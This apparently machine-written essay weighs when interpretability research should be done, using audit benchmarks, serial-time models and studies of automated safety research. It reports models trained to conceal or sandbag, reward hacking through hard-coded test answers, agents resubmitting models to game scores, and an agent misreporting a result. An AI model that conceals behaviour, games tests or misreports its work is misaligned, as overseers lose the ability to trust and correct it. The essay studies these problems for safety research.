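How much interpretability helped depended on how the researchers trained the models. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. The table shows the percentage-point change in the agent's success rate when it had an interpretability tool as well as chat, averaged over five tools.

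| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The average slightly understates how much the better tools helped, because one of the five, which altered the model's activations to try to make it more honest, made results worse on every type of model. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, but they clearly helped with one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two of the prompting tools.

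These results fit earlier findings that challenged the practical use of sparse autoencoders, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025). The critic of 2023 was therefore mostly right about the tools of early 2026, at least for planted behaviours. AuditBench did not test the written descriptions of activations, which came out three months later.

Some of the safety benefit of existing tools may arrive later, without further progress in interpretability, because the agents using them may improve. On a model trained to cheat at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of following this up. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool surfaces and what an agent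 does with it may narrow as agents become more capable.

Defenders often reply that basic science pays off in ways nobody can predict. The 2023 critic thought this argument was too general, since it would justify astronomy equally well. It also doesn't help much in a dispute about timing, because nobody can say whether a benefit they can't describe will arrive before critical systems do.

### Nanda's argument for a portfolio

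Nanda argued against the threshold view in 2025, partly in response to Amodei. He criticized an argument he had once believed, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards because a clever deceptive model can say whatever we want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts.

His objection is that interpretability has problems as serious as those of testing from the outside. The tools miss things, partly because models use the same neurons to represent many concepts. Explanations are hard to confirm because nobody has an independent record of what a model is computing. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the clean structure that researchers tend to publish. A capable model might also learn to make its workings harder to read. Worst of all, ruling out deception means proving a negative, so researchers who understood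 99% of a model and found no deception could still be missing it in the other 1%.

He was more hopeful about finding positive evidence of misalignment, and about interpretability as one layer among several. Suppose two kinds of audit each miss 30% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 9% of dangerous models get past both, but if they miss the same models, 30% still do. So an interpretability tool that is no better than the existing tests can still help a lot if it misses different models. He also suggested manipulating a model's belief that it is being tested, and Anthropic did much the same with Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

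By then Nanda had come to favour simpler methods, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda made one large exception, saying he couldn't reason well about what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover.

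If Nanda is right, human researchers will never reach the threshold benefit, and only the incremental one counts, which may itself be temporary. He expects the tools to help most with early systems that are powerful but still well short of superintelligence, and he is pessimistic about any method once systems are far smarter than their overseers. On this view, interpretability has to be useful by the time models become dangerous and stops being reliable some time later, so tools that arrive after that would not help.

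### Do the benefits carry over to critical systems?

Two more audits show how much the result depends on the model being audited. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, set a much harder test. It gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. An opposing team had built all five to mislead the auditors.

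The auditors classified one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 hours with permission to retrain the models. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. Probes were more promising than methods that only examined the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms on benign models. The opposing team had trained the deceptive behaviour in directly, which may make it harder to detect than deception that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so the score means little. Still, success in auditing a model that isn't hiding anything is little evidence that an audit would work on one that is, and the critical systems people worry about most are the ones that hide things.

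Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that emerges over all of training could be more diffuse. Samuel Marks, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 exercise, told VentureBeat that Anthropic could probably catch hidden objectives in all current cases, but that this might not stay true.

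A change of model raises a separate problem, because much of the tooling built for one model doesn't work on the next. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and the next model's activations mean something different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their two language models from copies of the model under study, so each new generation needs a new pair. Retraining a probe takes little compute, but training copies of a frontier model presumably takes a lot.

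The method does carry over between models, and the same researchers used it on three, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6. Findings can carry over as well. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance. After writing a line ending in "grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same planning in Opus 4.6. They edited the description of the model's activations to refer to a mouse, turned it back into activations and fed these to the model, which then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines came out garbled. It's still decent evidence that a fact learned on a small model in 2025 was true of a far larger one a year later. Early work on weak models is therefore of some use to auditors of strong ones, as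 long as the strong ones keep a similar design.

Growth in capabilities can outpace even a safety benefit that carries over. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that risk is rising because alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities. Anthropic judged that the risk remained very low but was higher than for the models before Claude Mythos Preview. Interpretability could be making incremental progress under either assessment.

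### Tests that wear out

Amodei compares the future use of interpretability to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it worked. The comparison holds if the developer fixes the cause, for example by removing the faulty data behind the Russian replies and retraining the model. It fails if the developer trains the model until the scan looks clean, because that might remove only the signs of the fault that the scan can detect, and a second scan wouldn't show whether the fault remained. The 2023 critic listed this among the objections to interpretability, arguing that selecting against what a tool detects also selects for faults it can't detect.

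A developer therefore has to choose, for each tool, whether to use it for training or keep it as a test. The same tool can't fully provide both a better training signal and an independent check, so counting both benefits in full would overstate the total benefit of interpretability.

Something similar already happens when researchers develop the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models to improve the tools, so that they wouldn't tune them on the whole benchmark. Behavioural tests also lose value. Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test grew stronger during training, and interpretability was useful there partly because the ordinary tests had become less informative.

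Training away the signs that interpretability tools detect probably makes the tools less useful only on that model and the models developed from it. If a company trains its next model from scratch and fits new probes to it, those signs could return. Using the tools this way on early, weak models is therefore fairly safe. The loss is most serious for the last models before critical systems, when developers will be under the most pressure to train away whatever their tools find.

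## How much interpretability work has to be done in sequence?

If companies could hire enough researchers shortly before critical systems arrived, they could avoid the capability spillovers of a longer programme. The case for starting early therefore depends on the claim that hiring more researchers late can't shorten the work much.

### Soares's model of serial time

In 2022, Soares gave a toy model of this problem for alignment research as a whole, in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people could work on these in parallel,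 but nobody can finish a chunk in less than 25 years.

Now suppose powerful AI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 shareable person-years of work but bring AI forward by two years. Alignment would then fail, because only 24 years would remain for the chunks that take 25, even though the project would finish 90% of the work measured in person-years. Soares thought that people who defended their work by its favourable ratio of safety to capabilities progress were usually making this kind of trade.

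When work has to be done in sequence, 25 people can't do in one year what one person could do in 25, because the later parts need ideas that nobody has had yet. Soares doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thought that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them takes a new generation, trained enough to understand the problem and young enough to see it differently. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people join.

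The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. In this model, losing two years does no harm with 40 years left, because the remaining 38 are plenty for the chunks, or with 20 years left, because nobody would have finished the chunks anyway. The loss prevents the chunks from being finished only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Soares says his real picture is more complex, and if nobody knows how long the chunks take, each lost year adds some risk instead of either guaranteeing failure or making no difference. The model still shows that serial time can be worth a lot more than a count of person-years suggests, but not that any particular field is short of it.

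### Where interpretability falls

Soares's model doesn't transfer directly to interpretability, because his clearest example of parallel work was many people studying an artificial mind with transparency tools. His rule of thumb was that work is more parallel when it is close to observing how present systems behave, and more serial when it needs a good theoretical framework. His example of serial work was the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. A year later, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he ranked interpretability among the best research that many people can approach incrementally, but he expected it to need vision and genius too.

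These views are compatible if building the tools and using them are different kinds of work. Soares's army starts work after somebody has had enough success with transparency tools, and in 2022 he doubted that anyone would get that far in practice. His example shows that many people can use a good tool in parallel, but not how long inventing the tool takes or whether more inventors would speed it up. The field's history provides some evidence on both questions.

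### The steps from 2020 to 2026

The table gives dates for six steps, from the first circuits in an image classifier to a tool that Anthropic published in July 2026. The last column gives a judgement about whether researchers could have taken each step without the one above it.

| Published | Step | Months since the step above | Did it need the step above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Features and circuits in an image classifier | – | – |
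| December 2021 | Circuits in small transformers | 21 | Partly |
| September 2022 | Superposition demonstrated in toy networks | 9 | Hardly |
| October 2023 | Features extracted from a one-layer transformer | 13 | Partly |
| March 2025 | Circuits traced between features in a commercial model | 17 | Yes |
| July 2026 | The Jacobian lens | 16 | Hardly |

The starting point is *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that detect curves, dog heads and cars. They could also read some of the connections between neurons, including a circuit that assembled a car from wheels and windows. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they considered such neurons a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection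 is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They attributed neurons with several meanings to superposition, the crowding of concepts into too few neurons.

**Vision to transformers.** In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took the aim of reading algorithms out of a network's weights from earlier work on vision models. But they needed new mathematics for attention heads, and said that transformers required a pretty different approach. They studied attention-only models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. They reported much less success with MLP layers, the other main component of a transformer, which contain the neurons. Some of the 21 months also went to starting Anthropic, which was unrelated to research dependencies. Amodei describes leaving OpenAI with Chris Olah to found the company and turning to language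 models there.

**Superposition.** The next step hardly used the transformer work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network that has to squeeze a list of n features, x, into m numbers and then recover the list. Its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 20 features and five numbers, the same network without the ReLU always stores the five most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, and with features that are usually zero, it stores more than five by letting them overlap a little. This was a direct demonstration that superposition happens. But the idea dated from before 2022, as Elhage and colleagues said, and anyone with a laptop could have run an experiment like this in 2020. What the transformer work seems to have added was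 motivation, because most neurons in language models turned out to be a jumble.

**Sparse autoencoders.** In October 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's online interpretability series, that they had used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. They needed the idea of superposition, since otherwise there would be no reason to look for meaningful combinations of neurons. It is less clear whether they needed the demonstration of superposition, because Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that assuming something like it had already helped people find interpretable structure. The method came from signal processing.

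Amodei says that other groups discovered this use of sparse autoencoders in parallel with Anthropic. This suggests that one more team wouldn't have brought the discovery forward by much. When several groups reach the same idea at about the same time, it is usually because the things it depends on have only recently become available. One could also take the simultaneous discovery as a sign that the work is parallel, since several teams were searching and any one of them would have been enough.

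**Circuit tracing.** The clearest dependence in the table is that the Dallas study needed a way to extract features. Researchers had traced circuits before, but only where they could avoid the problem of the 25 connections, either in vision models with many clean neurons or among attention heads.

**The Jacobian lens.** If the chain were strictly serial, the newest tool would build on the Dallas study. It mostly doesn't. Anthropic's researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. All the layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, h, and at the last layer a fixed matrix, W_U, turns this list into a score for every word the model might say next. An older trick, the logit lens, applies W_U to the list at an earlier layer to see what the model is "thinking" at that point. It often gives nonsense in early layers,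 because they don't store information in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix for each layer,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Each entry of J_ℓ is the effect of a small change to one number at layer ℓ on one number at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and including effects on later words in the text. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying W_U gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h_ℓ unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

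The researchers used this tool to find the same kind of hidden step as in the Dallas example. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the word "spider" appears partway through the model's layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

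Unlike the substitute model in the Dallas study, the Jacobian lens needs no extra training, only one matrix per layer. It also gives less information, since it produces a list of single words and doesn't show which internal step caused which. Its designers consider it complementary to features and circuits. They trace it to the logit lens, to the tuned lens (which trains a correction for each layer), and to earlier work that used averaged Jacobians to link a subject to a fact about it, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. Its closest link to the table is to December 2021, because they credit Elhage and colleagues with first treating transformers as locally linear in this way. They also use superposition to define the set of patterns that the lens picks out.

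So the mathematics was probably within reach by 2022, but the findings may not have been. The researchers worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and don't know whether smaller models contain anything as rich. When they told models to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to show up more often in larger models. Some of the delay may therefore have been a wait for models worth studying, which neither more researchers nor an earlier start would have shortened.

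In the 76 months the table covers, one step clearly needed the one above it and two partly did. The table probably makes the field look more serial than it is, because histories leave out side branches. Most of these publications come from a single company, and the linear probes that Google deployed on Gemini aren't in the table. The months also measure the time between publications, so researchers could have been well into one step before they published the previous one. On the other hand, the same people did much of this work, and skills and software from one project must have helped with the next even where the mathematics didn't depend on it.

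### The longest delay

Superposition caused the field's longest delay, counting from when someone named the obstacle. In March 2020, a paper by Olah and colleagues called neurons with several meanings a major challenge. Researchers demonstrated superposition 30 months after that paper and extracted features from a one-layer transformer 43 months after it. Amodei says the difficulty of interpreting superposition blocked progress for a while.

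Different people could work on this conceptual problem at the same time, and to some extent they did, although it looks like one of Soares's serial chunks because it held up the whole field. Olah and colleagues had already sketched two possible solutions in 2020. One was to "unfold" a network so that jumbled neurons became pure features, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders do. The other was to train networks that don't form such neurons, which Anthropic attempted with SoLU in June 2022. With five times as many researchers, somebody might well have tried autoencoders on a language model a year or two sooner.

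Even the full 43 months is only about a seventh of the 25 years in Soares's model. But it is quite long compared with some forecasts of the time until critical systems arrive, and nobody knows how many more obstacles of this size there are.

### What extra people could achieve

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs on more processors, and the same formula works for researchers. Suppose today's field would take T years to finish a programme, and a share s of that time is serial. If the field becomes N times larger, and the parallel part divides up perfectly, the programme takes

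T × (s + (1 − s)/N)

years. The table gives the results for a programme that would take today's field ten years. The serial shares come from the dates above. The lower one counts only the 17 months before circuit tracing, which is 22% of the 76. The higher one adds the two gaps marked "partly", which makes 51 months, or 67%.

| Serial share | Today's field | Twice as many people | Ten times as many | A hundred times as many | Limit |
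|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 10 years | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 67% | 10 years | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

If the lower estimate of the sequential share is right, growing the field tenfold cuts a ten-year programme to three years, and a company that expects several years of warning could start late. If the higher estimate is right, the same growth saves three years, and even with unlimited hiring the programme would still take at least six and a half years. In both cases, growing the field from ten times its present size to a hundred times saves very little additional time.

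The estimates are rough, and the true share could be below both. Part of the 17 months before the Dallas study went to scaling up, from a one-layer transformer to tens of millions of features in commercial models. A larger team could presumably have done some of this faster, so not all of the work had to be done in sequence. But the formula overstates how much late hiring helps, because it assumes new people are as useful as experienced ones from their first day and don't need anyone to train them.

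When the total amount of work is large, even a small serial share can take many years. In Soares's model, a single researcher would need 1,000 years, and an unlimited number would need 25, because the four long chunks can run side by side. Only 2.5% of the work is serial, but no number of researchers could finish in 24 years. Whether interpretability will be ready in time therefore depends more on the length of the longest chain of dependent steps than on its share of the total work.

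### Tools that improve through use

A commenter under Soares's 2023 post gave a different account of how interpretability progresses. In the commenter's view, the field is partly theoretical but also produces tools, which improve because people use them. The examples were cars, guns and deep learning libraries such as PyTorch, which thousands of people improved by complaining, adding options and rewriting parts of it. The commenter therefore hoped for an excellent interpretability package that every PyTorch user also uses, more than for any single insight.

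The progression from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens supports this account. Several groups each improved a simple tool, and the latest version can read layers that earlier ones couldn't. Anthropic released code for it and a demonstration on open models that anyone can try. Wide use would help interpret its unclear results. At some positions the top words make no sense to its designers, who don't know whether they reflect noise, a concept with no one-word name, or something real that the designers fail to recognise. A few thousand users looking at different models could sort many such cases in parallel.

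Improvement through use is also sequential, because people can't find a tool's faults before it exists, and its designers can fix them only in the next version. But each cycle might take only weeks, and more users shorten it. A crash programme would therefore gain a lot from extra people if it began with decent tools, and rather little if it began with none.

The commenter accepted that this has a drawback. PyTorch improved because people needed it every day to build models. If interpretability tools improve in the same way, it will be because engineers use them every day to build models, and the capability spillovers will grow with the number of users. The work may be more parallel than Soares feared, but the most natural way of dividing it is also the one that speeds up capabilities most.

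### Ten to thirty years?

Some people think the serial part of alignment is still decades long. In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, the forum writer Raemon builds on Soares's argument and asks whether we need 10 to 30 years of serial research. He thinks it at least 60% likely that aligning superhuman AI is very hard. He also thinks that even a 15% chance that it requires a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it crazy to race towards powerful AI as Anthropic does. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both of Elhage's papers, agreed that 15% would change the argument, but put the chance at about 5%. He later said 2% to 5%, adding that he might give a much higher probability to the problem taking at least some years of serial research with models stronger than today's.

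Raemon expects it to take decades to develop what he calls technical philosophy, the ability to reason about abstract concepts precisely enough that the reasoning survives extreme optimisation by a much smarter system. He isn't asking about interpretability in particular. Better tools for looking inside models might help with technical philosophy but aren't a substitute for it, so interpretability could be ready in time and alignment still be late. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee speaking for himself, questioned whether anyone has to solve the whole problem at once. He suggested that AI of medium power might help people take the next step safely, so that AI systems would do some of the serial work.

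The five gaps in the chain of interpretability work average about 15 months. At that pace, ten years of serial work would require eight more steps and thirty years would require 24, each dependent on the one before. Only one of the five gaps so far clearly involved that kind of dependence, so a serial chain of ten years or more looks unlikely if the future resembles the past. The current open problems don't obviously form such a chain either. For the Jacobian lens, they include extending it to concepts that need several words, finding out how the patterns it reads get there, and testing it on smaller models. Separate teams could start on all of these now.

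The exception is a problem that may need a new concept. The lens might show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model combines them, and its designers suspect there is further structure that a list of concepts can't capture. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues couldn't settle on a definition of a feature and gave three candidates. Olah and colleagues had offered their claim that features are the basic unit of neural networks as speculation, and compared it to the three claims of early cell theory, one of which was badly wrong. If features turn out to be the wrong unit, researchers will have to redo much of the work since 2020 with a better one. That would be the kind of serial work Soares described, and researchers couldn't predict how long it would take from the short gaps between past steps.

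## Could the work wait until systems are close to critical?

The field's history suggests that a much larger team could do a good part of interpretability research in a few years, unless it met another obstacle like superposition. Waiting is therefore a serious option. If most researchers waited until critical systems were near, they would cause few capability spillovers in the meantime and might do the work better.

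### Why later might be better

Later models make better research subjects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the 2023 calls to pause or slow AI development made little sense, because slowing down to work on aligning the models of the time "felt like trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and uses the contrast to argue for slowing down now. He doesn't say that interpretability should have waited, and his company worked on it throughout those years. But his argument also applies to interpretability, because researchers can't check whether a tool detects deception in a model that doesn't deceive.

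Auditors have tested their methods on models with planted faults, but according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Models that misbehave without being trained to would be a better test, and researchers will probably have more of them later.

The bacteria comparison is less convincing for basic mechanisms. Much of what biologists learned from bacteria about how genes work turned out to be true of humans. Similarly, the finding that Claude plans its rhymes in advance carried over from a small model to a much larger one. Stronger models can also be harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported that OpenAI's method for explaining neurons worked worse on larger models.

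That method also shows how quickly early results go out of date. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The researchers scored each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would be active and comparing the predictions with the neuron's real activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. It's hard to see how an auditor would use the explanations today, since GPT-2 is obsolete and most researchers have moved from neurons to features. The procedure has lasted longer because later researchers adapted it to features.

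People and money should also be easier to find when systems are close to critical, because the danger will be more obvious. AI systems might be able to do much of the work by then.

### How much can AI systems do already?

AI companies have planned for some time to use AI systems for safety research. *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, divides the future into three periods and calls the middle one "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". In that period, AI can do much of the research but people can still roughly follow it. The essay suggests that adequate safeguards will probably exist by the third period only if AI has greatly accelerated safety research in the second. But its goals for the first period already include getting interpretability to the point of strong assurances, and it warns that the second period could end abruptly.

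AI systems have made the most progress on labelling features. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open pipeline for labelling them. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label. To test the label, another model uses it to guess which new texts will activate the feature.

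*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that using this pipeline on 540 features cost about $50, with $5 for writing the explanations and $45 for scoring them. At that price, labelling the 30 million features of the Dallas study would cost about $280,000, and scoring the labels another $2.5 million. A company could pay that at any time, so there is little reason to do this work years in advance.

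Newer methods may make it even cheaper. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. This avoids collecting texts that activate each feature. The trained model could also explain features from autoencoders not used in its training and, with a small added component, features from other language models.

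Choosing the right feature for a purpose is harder. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as text written in Portuguese, among 131,072 features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The agents wrote their own test sentences, looked at which features responded and submitted one for each concept. Tan and colleagues scored each feature on how strongly it responded to the concept, how little it responded to similar texts without the concept, and how well it steered the model towards the concept when they strengthened it. The table compares the best score by any agent on each measure with the score of features that human experts chose.

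| Measure | Best agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 75.4 | 100 (by definition) |
| Ignoring similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three, for the best single agent | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Some of the agents' work was good. When looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the candidate responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But the agents often designed a sensible experiment and then misread the result. When looking for a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that had responded more strongly to its English test sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese one (3.81). The agents' scores tended to rise with the general ability of the underlying model (a rank correlation of 0.8), which supports waiting for better models.

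Other researchers have given agents a larger part of the job. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it redo six published circuit analyses. They told it which attention heads and other components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what each one did. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, ran experiments and revised the hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls per component. Its answers were competitive with the experts' but usually didn't match them perfectly. Claude did about as well when it designed no experiments and read a fixed set of results once.

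Agents can already do a lot of routine interpretability, but it isn't clear how much today's interpretability tools help them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which activation oracles gave agents no clear gains, and calls this an open challenge. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent uncovered hidden behaviours most often with tools for writing prompts.

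### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

The most impressive evidence for automated safety research comes from outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August with Anthropic's involvement, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of models. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. It then had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to train the model, and posted the result for the others.

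The agents tried to raise a score built from three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved gets zero. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.29, where an ordinary average would give 0.37. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

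For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers had ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so this wasn't a fair contest, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. Agents still cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

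They also ran a test closer to what a company would do once its systems were close to critical. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, and the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

None of this work was interpretability, since the agents changed how models behaved without having to explain why. They could also measure their progress, because benchmarks already existed for each failure. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark, and as Chen and colleagues say, the agents then have nothing to improve against. Finding such failures is one of the main things people want interpretability to do. The study is therefore good evidence that automation will help with failures people already know how to measure, but rather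 weak evidence that interpretability can wait.

The agents' heavy reliance on existing literature counts against waiting. On jailbreaks, they combined safety training with editing the "refusal direction", a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers published this finding in 2024, two years before the agents used it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same published approach, and in a run without the survey of earlier research they closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. That comparison rests on a single run of each kind. But if agents mostly extend published work, a field that had waited would give them less to extend.

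### Checking the results

Automated research is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Scoring a feature's label is fairly crisp, but deciding whether clean probe results mean that a new model isn't scheming is very fuzzy, because nobody can safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does.

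Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes on fuzzy tasks to be harder to catch than people's. Training an agent on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents built from the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but here a company could release a dangerous system because of an error that no one has corrected yet.

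There are mild versions of this already. In tests by Tan and colleagues, an agent built on the model GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms. It checked its candidate against a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the feature responded strongly. This should have ruled the feature out, but the agent's report dismissed the response as negligible. A reviewer who read only the report would have missed the error. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

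Comparing an agent's answers with published ones doesn't solve the problem. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the analyses it was supposed to rediscover. Some published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 texts, that token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. They propose checking whether components with the same description are interchangeable, which doesn't require human answers for comparison.

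If people still have to check the work, a late start can gain only so much from automation. By Amdahl's law, if checking takes a fifth of the effort, agents can make the same team at most five times faster. Going faster than that would take more people who know enough to check the work, or better ways of checking, and training people and developing methods both take time.

### Few years at the brink

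In 2022, Soares argued against waiting through an imagined conversation with an unusually conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher wants to build stronger systems now, so that there will be an artificial mind to study, and promises to pause when systems are close to critical. Soares doubts that much time will remain by then. He expects several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time, and he argues that the field publishes most of its ideas, secrets leak, and excited people will convince themselves that it is safe to continue. The researcher concedes that there might be few calendar years left, but says there will be many researcher-years, because the best minds and a lot of money will move to alignment once there is a misaligned system to study. Soares replies that this only works if alignment needs little serial work.

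The researcher in the dialogue now has a better answer than he had in 2022, because fast AI researchers could shorten serial work as well as parallel work by speeding up each step. An average step in interpretability has taken 15 months so far. Suppose five of those months went on running experiments, and AI did everything else ten times faster. Each step would then take six months, and a chain of eight dependent steps would take four years instead of ten. If the experiments could also go ten times faster, the chain would take one year.

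The length of the experiments therefore matters a great deal. The agents in Chen's study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks were ready. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, and observing them reliably to take many long runs. They fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Four years may also be too long, since Soares expected us to have only a handful of years if we were lucky.

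In 2023 another safety researcher gave the name "endgame safety" to work that can't be done until just before powerful AI arrives, or even after, such as checking the final system's code for bugs. He accepted that this work is important but argued that it is no reason to bring the endgame forward. Hurrying towards it is like having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work. It would be better for them to spend those years on work that can be done now, and do the endgame work when the time comes.

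A commenter objected that this was unfair to the people who want to move faster, who think that building stronger systems now would lengthen the period in which good alignment research is possible, for example by making AI improve gradually instead of suddenly. The researcher answered that this argument depends on guessing which obstacles will slow progress in capabilities and safety, and in what order.

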